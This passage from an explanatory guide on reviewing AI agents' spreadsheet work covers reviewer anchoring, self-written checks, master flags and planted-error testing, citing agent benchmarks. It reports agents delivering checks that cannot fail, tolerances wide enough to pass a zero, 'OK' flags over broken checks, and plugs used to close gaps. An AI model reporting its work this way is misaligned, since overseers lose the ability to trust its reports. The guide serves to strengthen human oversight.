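A cross-estimate usually involves choices, and a reviewer who has already seen the answer may make them differently. People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Suppose the agent loses West's February sales of $300,000 and delivers a total of $3.1 million. An independent estimate of $3.6 million, based on the yearly average payment of $3,000, gives a difference of −$500,000, which is outside the $360,000 tolerance. But a reviewer who has already seen the $3.1 million might use the average from a slow quarter, $2,750, and either average would be easy to defend. The estimate then falls to $3.3 million, the difference shrinks to −$200,000 and the check passes.

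If the estimate moves a fraction a of the way toward the delivered figure, the difference between them shrinks to 1 − a times its original size, which has the same effect as dividing the tolerance by 1 − a. An estimator who unknowingly moves the estimate halfway toward the delivered figure effectively doubles a $360,000 tolerance to $720,000.

Experiments show that auditors' expectations drift toward the client's recorded values. Kinney and Uecker (1982) found results consistent with anchoring and warned auditors about forming expectations with those values in view. Biggs and Wild (1985), in *An Investigation of Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, asked practicing auditors to predict values and to state how large a difference they would accept without investigation. The auditors' judgments leaned toward the unaudited figures.

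Auditors might have corrected this bias later in the procedure, for example by looking into the account more closely before accepting it. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, tested that possibility with senior-level auditors. One group received the client's current-year figures before forming an expectation, and the other received them afterward. Both groups then investigated an unusual change in an account that contained a material misstatement.

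Auditors who had seen the figures first remained biased to the end, favoring explanations in which the client's balance was right and information that supported those explanations. Those who had made their own estimates first considered competing explanations more, were better at picking out the most relevant information and were significantly more likely to identify the misstatement.

These experiments tested auditors working on accounts, not people reviewing an agent's workbook, but the same thing could easily happen in such a review because the agent's final message often begins with the total.

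### Writing the estimate down first

A reviewer can prevent much of this drift by writing down the estimate and the threshold before seeing the result. For the sales workbook, one line is enough: 1,200 invoices from the offices, $3,000 from the bank, $3.6 million expected, investigate beyond $360,000. The reviewer can write it while the agent is still working, but should keep it out of the agent's instructions, because the agent could otherwise fit its total to the estimate.

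Making the estimate early doesn't help if its inputs aren't independent of the work it checks. If the $3,000 average came from last quarter's workbook, and the same agent had included tax by mistake in both quarters, the estimate would contain the same error.

US regulators tried to make part of this principle a rule. PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures* describes a June 2024 proposal that would have barred auditors from basing an expectation on the company's own amount, a practice it calls circular auditing. The proposal hasn't become a rule. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that the board's new leaders had dropped nearly all pending rule-writing projects. The current agenda in PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project to replace the existing standard.

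A written estimate can still be wrong, so the reviewer needs to be able to revise it. AS 2305 lets auditors reconsider their methods after an unexpected difference, but by then they have seen the recorded amount and are again inclined to match it. The reviewer can limit this bias by keeping the original estimate beside the new one and changing an input only when a document supports the change. For example, a contract showing that a large customer left in January would justify a lower average payment. The reviewer should also look for facts that would raise the estimate, such as a price increase, because someone who looks only for reasons to lower it will probably find one.

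## Checks written by the agent that did the work

If an agent misreads a request, the checks it writes usually contain the same misreading, so they pass. A reviewer can avoid fitting an estimate to the agent's figure by writing the estimate down before seeing the result. The agent has no similar safeguard, because it has already decided what the request means by the time it writes its checks.

### How a misreading gets into a check

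Some of the agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested had to model wages on a bi-weekly schedule and paid the full monthly salary twice a month. Suppose an employee earns $5,200 a month, or $62,400 a year. A bi-weekly schedule has 26 paydays, so each payment should be $2,400. The agent enters 24 payments of $5,200 instead, which come to $124,800, and then adds four checks:

| Check on annual pay | Workbook | Reference figure | Result |
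|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the sum of the payments | $124,800 | $124,800 | Pass |
| Matches the number of payments times the amount | $124,800 | 24 × $5,200 = $124,800 | Pass |
| Matches the cash paid out | $124,800 | $124,800 | Pass |
| Matches twelve monthly salaries | $124,800 | 12 × $5,200 = $62,400 | Fail |

The first three reference figures depend on the faulty payment schedule, but the fourth depends only on the monthly salary, which the agent read correctly. An agent can therefore catch its own misreading by calculating the same quantity without using the misread instruction. But it has no particular reason to try this, since it has no sign that anything is wrong.

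Some requests give the agent no second way to check its result. For example, if the agent assigns sales by invoice date instead of delivery date, the request may contain nothing that conflicts with that choice.

### Programmers who checked other people's programs

Software engineers studied checks of this kind long before AI agents existed. For the 1990 paper *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha and colleagues had 24 programmers add checks to eight existing programs. Working from the specification, the programmers wrote 477 checks. The number of checks a programmer wrote had no clear link to how well they worked, and some checks raised false alarms.

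Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, cites the wide variation among those programmers as evidence that the choice of checks matters. It also matters in an agent's workbook, where forty passing checks aren't necessarily better evidence than four, especially if all forty compare sums of the same column.

The programmers had not written the programs they were checking, so their checks were more independent than an agent's checks on its own work. Even so, one of their checks, a complete rewrite of the program from the specification, caught only 13 of 80 failures (16%). A rewrite misses any failure in which both versions give the same wrong answer. One rewrite can't establish a typical rate, but the result is a reason not to treat a second calculation as proof.

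The checks in the experiment did find faults that voting had missed. In voting, several separately written programs process the same input, and a disagreement among their answers signals a fault. A check inside a program can also test the steps before the final answer, which voting does not compare.

In the invoice example, the faulty join raised the number of rows from 1,200 to 1,212, and a later filter brought it back to 1,200. Three agents that made the same two mistakes would deliver the same total, so a vote among them would not catch the mistakes. A row-count check directly after the join would fail in all three workbooks.

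### A programmer who checked his own code

Rosenblum was closer to an agent's position, because he wrote checks for his own code. He and a colleague each wrote about half of Yeast, a program of roughly 12,000 lines that carries out actions when certain events occur. Rosenblum's half contained 116 assertions, while his colleague used none. An assertion is a condition that must be true at a particular point in a program, and the computer tests it whenever it reaches that point.

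After releasing the program to others in their company, the two found 19 faults, ten of them in Rosenblum's half. He compared each fault with the checks:

| What caught the fault, or could have | Faults |
|---|---|
| One or more of his checks caught it | 8 |
| A check of a familiar kind could have caught it, but he hadn't written one | 6 |
| A separate routine that tests the use of memory caught it | 2 |
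| Only a more powerful kind of check could have caught it | 3 |

Rosenblum's checks caught 42% of the faults. The six missing checks would have raised that to 74%, though it is easier to think of a check after the fault has appeared. He concluded that even an incomplete set of conditions can detect faults reliably if it captures what the program is supposed to do. His figures support a weaker claim, because the checks he wrote missed more than half of the faults. He also built the tool and classified the faults himself, and the count leaves out any fault that nobody found.

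All 19 faults concerned how parts of the program fitted together. Rosenblum saw no clear correlation between the location of a fault and the location of the check that revealed it. Errors in workbooks can also show up away from their source. If an agent imports a loan with the wrong sign on one sheet, the first check to fail may be the one on the balance sheet, three sheets later.

### What the author of the work can check best

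An author knows which shortcuts the work contains and can add a check for each. One check that Rosenblum recommends covers the last branch of a rule that sorts items into groups. In his example, code treats a piece of text as a name if it starts with a letter, as a number if it starts with a digit, and as a quotation otherwise. The check tests that any text in the last group starts with a quotation mark.

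An agent might sort invoices by office code, putting N under North, S under South and everything else under West. If five invoices worth $15,000 have no office code, they end up under West, and the company's total is still right. Checking that every invoice under West has the code W would reveal the error, but a reviewer who hasn't seen the sorting rule probably wouldn't think to do that.

An agent can also check whether its result matches a value it assumed in order to calculate that result. In one of the tasks that Poeltl and colleagues set, the value of a company depends on a discount rate, which depends on the value of the company's shares. A modeller starts with a guess at the share value and recalculates until the guess and the result agree. If an agent guesses $60 million, gets $80 million and stops there, the discount rate is inconsistent with the result, and a check that compares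 the two share values shows a difference of $20 million. The agent doesn't need an outside figure for this check, because both values are already in the calculation.

But checks contain mistakes too. Rosenblum gives an example of a check on a sorted list, which requires that each item be no larger than the next and that every item in the original appear somewhere in the result. He describes the check as excluding duplicates, but the formula as printed accepts them. If the original amounts are $100, $100 and $200, and the program returns $100, $200 and $200, the result meets both conditions even though one amount is wrong. A control total would catch the error, because the result adds up to $500 instead of $400.

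According to Rosenblum, an effective check states an important property of the result and doesn't merely restate the program. His check on a whole-number square root is a good example. If the program returns y as the root of x, the check requires

y² ≤ x < (y + 1)²

For x = 30 and y = 5, this gives 25 ≤ 30 < 36, so the check passes. It would fail for a root of 4 or 6, whatever method the program used.

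### Checks that cannot fail

The agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested often restated their own calculations. The researchers ran 20 agents on their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, combining eight models with up to four kinds of software that let a model work on a spreadsheet. They graded each workbook on 105 to 126 criteria, including whether its answers were accurate and whether it had check rows. The best agent met their standard on 16% of the 101 tasks.

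A workbook can contain check rows that provide almost no protection. In one task, GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, set each forecast to the average of the past five years. It then checked that each forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. An average always falls within that range, so the check could fail only if the averaging formula was broken.

Suppose sales grew by 4%, 6%, 5%, 7% and 8%, and the agent checks that the average lies between the lowest and highest figures. The average is 6%, so the check passes. If the agent copies the last figure as 80%, the average rises to 20.4%, but the check still passes because 20.4 lies between 4 and 80. Comparing the average with a growth forecast from a bank or trade association could reveal the error.

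This combination of Astra and Codex performed best of the agents in the study. Poeltl and colleagues report that its sense checks compared results only with figures from the same workbook.

A shortcut can satisfy a check for the same reason. One task included costs that the model had to calculate day by day. A cost of $100 a day comes to $36,500 a year, $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the annual cost by 12 gets $3,041.67 for every month. If it then checks that the twelve months add up to the annual cost, the check passes, although every monthly figure is wrong. Multiplying the daily cost by the number of days in January would expose the shortcut.

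### An "OK" over broken checks

Workbooks with many checks often have a master flag, a single cell that shows whether all of them passed. In an attempt by the model Grok 4.6, Poeltl and colleagues found this formula:

IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL")=0, "OK", "FAIL")

COUNTIF counts the cells in a range that match a condition. Here it counts how many of the 24 cells from D7 to D30 contain "FAIL", and the flag shows "OK" if there are none.

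However, a check that breaks shows an error instead of "FAIL". If an amount arrives as text instead of a number, for example, subtracting it can produce #VALUE!. COUNTIF counts only the cells that show "FAIL", so all 24 checks could show #VALUE! and the flag would still show "OK".

Counting passes instead of failures solves the problem. If 24 checks each show "PASS" on success, the flag should show "OK" only when COUNTIF finds 24 passes. Any failed check, broken check or empty cell brings the count below 24.

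Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks, from several agents, in which the master flag showed "OK" even though checks were broken. Some agents also delivered files with formulas that returned the error #NAME? as soon as a spreadsheet program recalculated them. A flag that counts only the word "FAIL" does not catch that error either.

### What the remaining errors reveal

Poeltl and colleagues looked for the main cause of the error in every attempt that gave a wrong answer. The last column of this table gives a kind of check that could expose each cause.

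| Cause | Share | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | A comparison with a figure from the requester |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | A comparison with an expert's method |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | A count of blank and broken cells after recalculating the delivered file |
| Faulty construction | 11% | An invariant, such as the expected number of loan payments |
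| No sense check on an implausible result | 2% | A bound, such as a maximum of 100% for a market share |

In one case from the last row, an agent let the share of customers who used a product grow past 100%, and its estimate of the market was about 50 times too large.

Checks for construction errors may still be necessary despite the small shares at the bottom of the table. The table counts only the errors left after the agents had finished their own checking, so the percentages don't measure what that checking removed. Suppose the agents originally made ten construction errors for each one that remained. For every 100 wrong attempts in the table, their checks would have removed 99 construction errors and left 11. The checks would have been very useful, and misreading would still account for 44% of the remaining errors.

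Faulty construction and delivery caused 13% of the wrong attempts by the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, compared with 47% among the other eight. These 12 stronger agents made far fewer errors of those kinds, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. The improvement may have come from more careful building or better checking, but it did little to reduce the errors that an agent would repeat when checking its work against its own reading.

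Professional judgment is particularly hard to test with checks built into the work. In one task, an agent built a model in which a company repaid its debt only out of cash and left a committed credit line unused. Every loan balance in such a model can still roll forward correctly. A lender would notice the unused credit line, but an agent that overlooked it is unlikely to write a check for it.

### Agents that test their own code

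Researchers have measured self-written checks more directly in programming, where a separate set of tests can show whether the code is right.

In one study, agents wrote finite-element code, which can calculate how far a beam bends under a load by dividing the beam into many small pieces. One test that an agent wrote for its own code had a tolerance so wide that an answer of zero passed. For example, if a beam should bend by 3 millimeters and the test allows a difference of 5 millimeters, a program that returns zero passes. The same thing can happen in a workbook when a tolerance that suits the company's total is also applied to a small account. With a tolerance of $5,000, an empty cell passes for an account that should hold $4,200.

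In FeatureArc, another study of agents' code, 52.7% of the stages that ended on a passing self-test were right, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The two percentages show how strong the evidence from a pass was:

(52.7 / 47.3) / (50.4 / 49.6) ≈ 1.10

Stages with correct code ended on a passing self-test only about 1.1 times as often as stages with wrong code. Learning that the agent's last test had passed would therefore give a reviewer almost no more reason to trust the code. As with the workbooks, this ratio doesn't measure how many errors the agents found and fixed along the way.

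A third study found that agents' own checks missed between 52% and 89% of failures in four domains. If 20% of deliverables are wrong and the checks pass every correct one, 11.5% of the work that passes is wrong when the checks miss 52% of failures, and 18.2% when they miss 89%.

The same study found that telling the agent what the checks were for cut the share of missed failures from 69% to 6% in a single domain. On the same assumptions, the share of passing work that is wrong would fall from 14.7% to 1.5%. Other tasks may gain much less, but a requester can explain the purpose in a sentence, for example that the checks have to catch sales recorded in the wrong quarter because regional bonuses depend on them.

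### From code to workbooks and reports

The percentages from these studies don't apply directly to workbooks. A programmer can run a function on thousands of inputs, and a mistake that has no effect on the first may show up on the fiftieth. A workbook usually has one set of inputs, so each check makes only one comparison. But a workbook for a known business often has outside figures to check against, such as a bank balance or last year's accounts, and new software may have no such figures.

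The ways checks fail carry over from programs to spreadsheets better than the failure rates do. A tolerance that accepts zero is useless in both, and the MBABench-2.0 workbooks, like the programs, contain checks that only repeat their author's reasoning.

Written reports are even harder to check. An agent can check that the percentages in a table add up to 100 and that the text and the table give the same sales figure, but it has no similar test for the claim that higher prices caused sales to fall. A report may therefore pass all its numerical checks without its main conclusion having been checked.

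### Reference figures from the requester

The most direct remedy for a misreading is a figure from the person who made the request. It should be one that differs between the likely readings. For the employee on $5,200 a month, three readings of the pay schedule are plausible enough for an agent to adopt:

| Reading | Each payment | Payments a year | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks, as intended | $2,400 | 26 | $62,400 |
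| Half the salary twice a month | $2,600 | 24 | $62,400 |
| The full salary twice a month | $5,200 | 24 | $124,800 |

If the requester supplies the annual pay, the check catches the third reading but not the second. The amount of a single payment distinguishes all three readings, and the requester can copy it from an old payslip.

One figure can also expose an error that is too small for a reasonableness test. Poeltl and colleagues describe agents that used simple interest when the task called for the Canadian method, in which mortgage interest compounds twice a year. On a $400,000 mortgage at 6%, simple interest for the first month is $400,000 × 0.06 / 12 = $2,000. With the Canadian method, it is

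$400,000 × (1.03^(1/6) − 1) ≈ $1,975.45

The results differ by $24.55, or about 1.2%, so either would look reasonable to a reviewer. A lender's statement showing the first month's interest would show which is correct.

The comparison has to test the formula that the rest of the workbook uses. If the agent types $1,975.45 into the first month and leaves simple interest in the others, the check passes but the rest of the schedule is still wrong. The requester can prevent this by giving the agent one month's figure and keeping another for the review.

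Requesters don't always have such a figure. A forecast for a new product, for example, has no old payslip or bank statement to check it against. The requester can still work out one small case by hand, such as the revenue from a single customer in the first month. This takes a few minutes and forces the requester to settle questions that the instructions may have left open, such as whether a customer who joins on the 20th pays for the whole month.

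The requester's figure may be wrong or follow a different definition, so the agent should report any difference between it and the workbook. An agent under pressure to make the two figures agree may instead use a plug, an unsupported amount entered to close the gap.

### Checks fixed before the work starts

An agent can list its checks before it begins, with the source of each reference figure and the tolerance for each check. This prevents it from choosing a tolerance after it has seen the difference. If an agent already knows that its total is $4,000 too low, a tolerance of $5,000 can easily seem reasonable.

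Writing the checks early doesn't correct a misreading, because the same agent reads the same instructions. The main benefit is that the requester can read the list before the agent has spent any time on the work. For the quarterly sales, the list might contain these lines:

- Every invoice dated January 1 to March 31 appears once.
- Cancelled invoices stay in the total.
- Regional totals match the sales offices' figures to the cent.

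A manager who wanted sales by delivery date can spot the word "dated" in the first line, and may notice in the second that the agent is about to include cancelled invoices. Both choices would be much harder to find in a finished workbook of 1,200 rows.

If reading the list takes three minutes and a wrong deliverable wastes 600 minutes, as in the earlier calculations, reading it saves time on average when it prevents a wrong deliverable in more than one job out of 200. Misreading was behind 44% of the wrong attempts in MBABench-2.0, so that threshold seems easy to meet for any complicated request, though the benchmark's tasks were harder than most everyday jobs.

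The list works only if it states the agent's choices in ordinary language. "Total reconciles to source" would be true under either reading of the date, so it wouldn't prompt the manager to correct anything. The list should also include a question about the documents, such as whether any contradict each other. In FinBalance, feedback only about balancing made models worse at detecting contradictions.

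Agents sometimes discover halfway through a job that a planned check makes no sense, for instance because a sales office has no total to compare with. They should be able to drop the check, as long as the final list still shows it and the reason for dropping it. Otherwise, a failed check could disappear before the review.

### A separate checking agent

A reviewer can also give the finished work to a second agent. How much this helps depends on what the second agent has to decide.

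There is good evidence that agents can accurately answer narrow questions about a workbook. Poeltl and colleagues used an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 109 of their criteria, such as whether row labels are clear. They tested it on 218 examples, half of which contained a deliberate violation of one criterion. The agent judged each example three times and was wrong in 12 of the 654 verdicts, but the majority verdict was wrong for only one example. Most of its mistakes were therefore not repeated on the same example, so taking the majority corrected them.

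When experts graded 12 of the agents' workbooks by hand, the judge missed 11.1% of the violations they found, compared with 3.4% of the planted ones. It wrongly reported a violation in 1.8% of the cases where the experts saw none. Testing with planted errors therefore understated the judge's miss rate by about a factor of three, even though the researchers had tried to plant errors that weren't trivial to detect.

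A model might also favor work from its own family. To test this, the researchers had a second judge, built on Claude Fable 5.1, regrade 303 workbooks. An agent built on Fable 5.1 trailed one built on GPT-6 Astra by 11.28 points with the GPT judge and by 11.58 points with the Claude judge. The 0.30-point difference was well within the margin of error, so neither judge showed a clear preference for its own family.

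None of these results shows that a checking agent would notice a misread request. The judge worked from a fixed list of criteria, and a program, not the judge, checked the final numbers against known answers. A reviewer of ordinary work has no such answers, and a checking agent would have to interpret the request on its own.

Different agents can misread a question in the same way. One question in MBABench-2.0 asked how much cash had come in from issuing shares during a period. The correct answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents reported the total balance of share capital, 933.6 million. No model ran in more than four kinds of software, so the seven agents included at least two different models.

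If one of those seven had done the work and a reviewer had picked the checker at random from the other 19 agents, there would have been a 6/19 (32%) chance of picking another of the seven, which would have confirmed the wrong figure. Otherwise, the checker would have reported a different figure, giving the reviewer a reason to look at the question again. A second agent would have been well worth using here, though much weaker than an independent check. The true overlap could be higher or lower than 32%, because Poeltl and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a common mistake and some pairs of agents share a model.

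Rerunning the same agent is less effective against misreadings than against slips. If a sentence in the request leads a model to the wrong interpretation 90% of the time, a majority vote of three runs will be wrong 97% of the time, and the vote will make the wrong answer look more certain.

A second agent that receives the finished workbook with an explanation of its method may only check that the workbook follows the explanation. To get a more independent reading, the reviewer can give the second agent only the request and the source files, and ask how it would define the result before it sees the work. For the sales workbook, it might write that a sale belongs to the quarter in which the customer received the goods. If the first agent used the invoice date, the reviewer can ask the manager in one line which date to use.

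## Showing checks so that a reviewer can confirm them quickly

An agent that lists its checks before it starts can fill in the results at the end and deliver the list as a table. If the table fits on one screen, a reviewer can read it in a minute or two. The best place for the table is the first sheet of the workbook, since a reviewer with little time may never open the last sheet.

### A table of checks for the sales workbook

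Suppose the agent has merged the three regional files but used South's provisional file by mistake. Its table might look like this:

| What must agree | Workbook | Reference figure | Source of reference | Difference | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of invoices | 1,200 | 1,200 | Sales offices | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| North sales | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | North office | $0 | $0.01 | Pass |
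| South sales | $1,460,000 | $1,500,000 | South office | −$40,000 | $0.01 | Fail |
| West sales | $900,000 | $900,000 | West office | $0 | $0.01 | Pass |
| Invoice numbers missing, extra or repeated | 0 | 0 | Files the agent read | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Total sales, rough estimate | $3,360,000 | $3,600,000 | Offices' invoice count × bank's average payment | −$240,000 | $360,000 | Pass |
| Total sales, exact | $3,360,000 | | Reviewer's own figure | | $0.01 | Open |

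The South row shows the reviewer where the error is and how large it is. The rough estimate passes despite this error because its tolerance is $360,000. A reviewer who can see that tolerance won't mistake the pass for confirmation of the exact total.

The sources help the reviewer judge which errors each row could have caught. The South office's own total can reveal that one of the files the agent read was out of date, but the comparison of invoice numbers can't, because it relies on those files.

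The agent leaves the last reference figure blank. When the reviewer types in $3,400,000 from the billing system, the difference becomes −$40,000 and that row fails too.

### Two numbers instead of "OK"

A cell that shows only "OK" gives the reviewer nothing to compare. If the check also shows both of the figures it compares, the reviewer can repeat the subtraction, notice a tolerance that is too wide, and see whether the workbook's figure matches the one in the agent's final message. For example, they could catch a discrepancy if the message reports sales of $3,400,000 and the table shows $3,360,000.

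Showing both numbers can also help a reviewer spot a problem when the numbers agree. In the law firm task from APEX-Accounting, the model reported that recoverable costs reconciled, and both figures were $0.00. A partner who knew that the firm had paid outside lawyers for its clients would have had reason to question the two zeros, but not the word "reconciled" on its own.

Showing every pair of numbers takes up space, however. FM magazine's *Excel modelling* advises against using a formula that returns TRUE or FALSE to test whether two balance sheet cells are equal, because a model with many time periods needs one such check for each period, and few people want to read them all. An agent can combine similar checks in one row that shows how many passed, how many it expected and the largest absolute difference. For the nine monthly sales figures, the row might read "9 of 9 match, largest difference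 $0". The reviewer can open the individual results if that row fails.

At least one reference figure should be a number the reviewer already has, so that they can check it without opening a source. The agent wrote all the other reference figures in the table, including those it attributes to the sales offices, and it may have copied one from its own workbook. If one of six reference figures is false, a reviewer who opens one source at random has only a 1 in 6 chance of finding it.

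### Testing the checks with planted errors

A reviewer can find out whether the checks respond to errors by planting a few in a copy of the workbook. The test works best on a version that passes every check, so the agent first has to replace the provisional South file. The reviewer then makes one change at a time:

1. Write down which rows should fail, and by how much.
2. Make the change in the copy and recalculate it.
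3. Compare the table of checks with the prediction.
4. Undo the change before making the next one, so that two errors can't cancel.

ICAEW recommends a similar routine for financial models, in which the modeller predicts how the results should respond to a change in an input and then compares. For the sales workbook, four changes should have these effects:

| Change in the copy | Invoice count | Regional sales | Invoice numbers | Rough estimate |
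|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a West invoice for $2,800 | −1 | West −$2,800 | 1 missing | Pass |
| Duplicate a South invoice for $2,500 | +1 | South +$2,500 | 1 repeated | Pass |
| Relabel $50,000 of South invoices as North | Pass | North +$50,000, South −$50,000 | Pass | Pass |
| Divide all West amounts by 1,000 | Pass | West −$899,100 | Pass | Fail |

A reviewer can find errors from how much a total changes, as well as from failed checks. If deleting a $2,800 invoice makes West's sales fall by $5,600, a formula is counting that invoice twice.

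The reviewer should paste the duplicate invoice directly below the last one, in row 1,202 if the invoices fill rows 2 to 1,201. If the formulas cover only the original rows, they will ignore the duplicate and every check will still pass. The workbook's figures are correct for now, but they will be wrong as soon as someone adds an invoice at the bottom.

Some checks may not update because the agent ran them in a script and pasted the results into the table. To test these, the agent has to run the script again on the altered copy. The table should mark pasted results so that the reviewer doesn't expect them to change.

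The reviewer should also make a harmless change, such as sorting the invoices by date, and confirm that all the checks still pass. If one fails after the sort, it depends on row order and will raise false alarms.

The test can reveal missing checks. If the reviewer changes the date of a $2,500 invoice from February to March, two monthly totals become wrong, but no row in the table fails. The agent can add a check that compares each month's sales with the billing system.

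However, the test shows only that the checks respond to changes, not that their reference figures are right. If the agent had taken South's reference total from the provisional file as well, all four changes would still produce the predicted failures, even though South's sales were $40,000 too low before the test began. Nor would the test reveal that the agent had misread an instruction.

Four changes are also too few to estimate a catch rate. Checks that miss half of all errors would still catch all four about 6% of the time. With twenty changes, such checks would almost always miss at least one, but checks that miss 10% of errors would still catch all twenty 12% of the time. These figures assume that planted errors are no easier to catch than real ones, but the GPT-based judge of financial workbooks caught planted errors much more easily.

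A simplified test can be worse than none if it hides failures that occur in the full system. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes an early test of how reliably a model could use software tools. With only three tools and the model's randomness turned off, every attempt succeeded. In the full simulation, where agents had 19 possible actions, tool use failed repeatedly. A reviewer testing a workbook's checks should therefore plant errors in a copy of the complete workbook, not in a ten-row sample.

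### What modelling standards ask for

ICAEW recommends a dedicated summary of all checks. The master check, a single flag that covers them all, should appear in the frozen pane of every worksheet so that it stays visible during scrolling. Modellers should also use color to highlight failures.

FAST Standard Organisation's *The FAST Standard* (2019), a set of design rules for spreadsheet models, also puts master checks and alerts in the frozen pane. It requires the modeller to keep an up-to-date list of the model's limitations and weaknesses and include it in the standard printout. For the sales workbook, the agent might write in this list that it used invoice dates and that nobody has confirmed whether South's amounts include tax.

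A reviewer can't rely on an "OK" in the frozen pane or on a summary sheet if the checks underneath are broken, as in the workbooks whose master flags ignored error values. FAST also warns that when a formula chooses between two calculations, Excel doesn't show an error in the one it isn't using. Suppose a workbook has a switch for including cancelled invoices, and the formula for that option refers to a deleted cell. Every check passes while the switch is off. Turning it on in a copy would expose the fault, so the reviewer should include each switch in the test.

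ICAEW and FAST both tell modellers to perform each calculation only once and refer back to it, which prevents two versions from becoming inconsistent. This also removes the possibility of a check, because a check needs a second figure. ICAEW recommends an equality check for values that the model calculates separately, and FAST accepts adding up totals a second time as a check.

When several percentages must add up to 100%, ICAEW recommends calculating the last one from the others. This keeps the total consistent, but it also means that checking the total can't reveal a wrong share. Suppose the company divides a shared cost between North at 35%, South at 40% and West at the remaining 25%. If the agent enters South's share as 45%, West's falls to 20% and the sum is still 100%. To catch the error, the agent would have to compare the percentages with the document that set them.

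ICAEW also tells modellers not to use "balancing" calculations to bring a list of figures to a desired total. This rules out many plugs, but its recommendations on checks don't require a reference figure from outside the model, so a workbook could follow them and still compare its figures only with each other. FAST doesn't cover testing, although it encourages modellers to consider it.

### Published checks from a simulated town

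Regmi and colleagues' study is a useful example of how to publish checks on a large body of work. They simulated the economy of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, in which 100 AI agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. Extra spending by tourists raised business revenue but hardly affected wages. To support such findings, they had to account for every rupee in the simulation.

One program checked each run as it finished. A second program, written in a different language, recalculated the main results from the raw data. For each agent, it also compared the change in money held with the sum of that agent's transactions. This comparison can catch a truncated data file that a check on the overall total might miss.

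The researchers published the results of 19 checks on 91 runs, including the failures:

| Check | Runs that passed | Cause of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 17 checks, including the agents' transactions | 91 each | None failed |
| Inequality figure in a summary file | 28 | The summary could pick up later changes to the same simulated town |
| Amount of text the models processed | 73 | One record included malformed responses that the other left out |

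The last row supports the explanation. Of the two models, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b, only gpt-oss-20b sometimes produced malformed responses, and all 18 failures came from its runs.

The inequality check failed in 63 runs, but Regmi and colleagues classed these results as warnings. They put the discrepancy at about 0.001 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for complete inequality. That is small, but it is about as large as the whole difference across the three levels of tourism they compared (0.6706 to 0.6716). The discrepancy would have mattered if they had used the summary file for that comparison, but they used the detailed data.

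A reader can check other figures in the paper without running any code. The researchers started 98 runs, excluded six because a third model couldn't complete them and excluded one under a rule they had fixed in advance, which leaves 91. Of these, 86 covered 336 simulated hours, four covered 2,016 and one covered 4,368. The total is

86 × 336 + 4 × 2,016 + 4,368 = 41,328

which matches the number of hourly records they report.

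The same arithmetic exposes a small mistake in a caption. One table describes its 73 Qwen runs as 336 hours long, but the list of runs implies that only 68 were, so the other five must be the longer ones. The mistake doesn't affect the main findings, but checks that compare figures can easily miss a wrong description.

Recalculating results in a second programming language protects against coding mistakes. It gives little protection against a poor definition, because the same researchers wrote both programs. If they had wrongly classed some payments as wages, both programs could have produced the same wrong total. But they published the raw data and the analysis code, so outsiders can test their definitions.

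### How people respond to displayed checks

Experiments with spreadsheet users suggest that visible checks help people find errors, but that people may stop looking too soon when a tool has pointed some out.

Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* describes an experiment in which Burnett, Cook and Pendse studied the benefits of assertions with 59 spreadsheet users. In spring 2002, two groups had to find and fix errors in spreadsheets. Both groups had a tool that showed how thoroughly they had tested each cell. For one group, the researchers also added assertions to the spreadsheets in advance.

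The assertions were mostly ranges of permitted values, which the software carried through the formulas. Suppose a student takes four quizzes, each scored from 0 to 100, but the formula for the average divides by 3. The software calculates that the result can range from 0 to 133. If the teacher has entered a range of 0 to 100 for the average, the software circles the conflict in red, even if the student's current average is a believable 80.

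*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) reports that the group with assertions found significantly more errors, and found them faster, than the group without. In a later study, users chose to enter their own assertions and did so quite accurately.

The results may not carry over fully to someone reviewing an agent's workbook. The assertions in the first experiment were probably better than an agent's checks on its own work, because computer scientists wrote them. Nearly all the group's studies used business students, and the software was a research spreadsheet with features that Excel lacked. The participants were also trying to fix errors, whereas a reviewer may only want to know whether to accept the file.

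Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Spreadsheet Debugging*, investigated whether a tool makes people less careful. Their experiment also had 59 participants, who searched a real spreadsheet for faulty formulas. A control group worked without help. Two other groups used a tool that highlighted suspicious formulas, and the researchers had planted additional errors that they knew the tool wouldn't highlight.

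The results indicate that people with the tool may finish too early and find fewer of the planted errors. They mainly missed errors that were not highlighted. When participants saw a warning about the tool's limits, they inspected the spreadsheet more carefully and missed fewer errors.

A table of passing checks could have the same effect, because a reviewer may treat everything in it as settled and everything else as unimportant. But Mukhtar and colleagues studied marks on suspected errors, not passes, and their participants weren't reviewing AI work. In Lijo's 2026 experiment, which is closer in subject, false reassurance did make the reviewer check far fewer figures, but the reviewer was an AI model.

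The warning takes so little effort to add that this evidence is enough to justify it. The agent can add a line below the table, such as "Not checked: whether sales belong in the quarter by invoice date or delivery date". A specific warning is probably more useful than a general reminder that the workbook may contain errors, because the reviewer can act on it immediately.

The way a tool reports a problem also affects how well people respond to it. Innovations Report's *Researchers To Help Exterminate Bugs In Spreadsheets, Web Applications* describes an experiment that compared pop-up messages with quieter signals, similar to the line under a misspelled word. People with the quieter signals found and fixed more errors and judged their own results more accurately. However, they were working inside the spreadsheet, while a reviewer who spends two minutes on a file could overlook a colored cell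 on the fifth sheet. A master check in the frozen pane stays in view and doesn't interrupt the reviewer as a pop-up would.

### How many checks a reviewer can use

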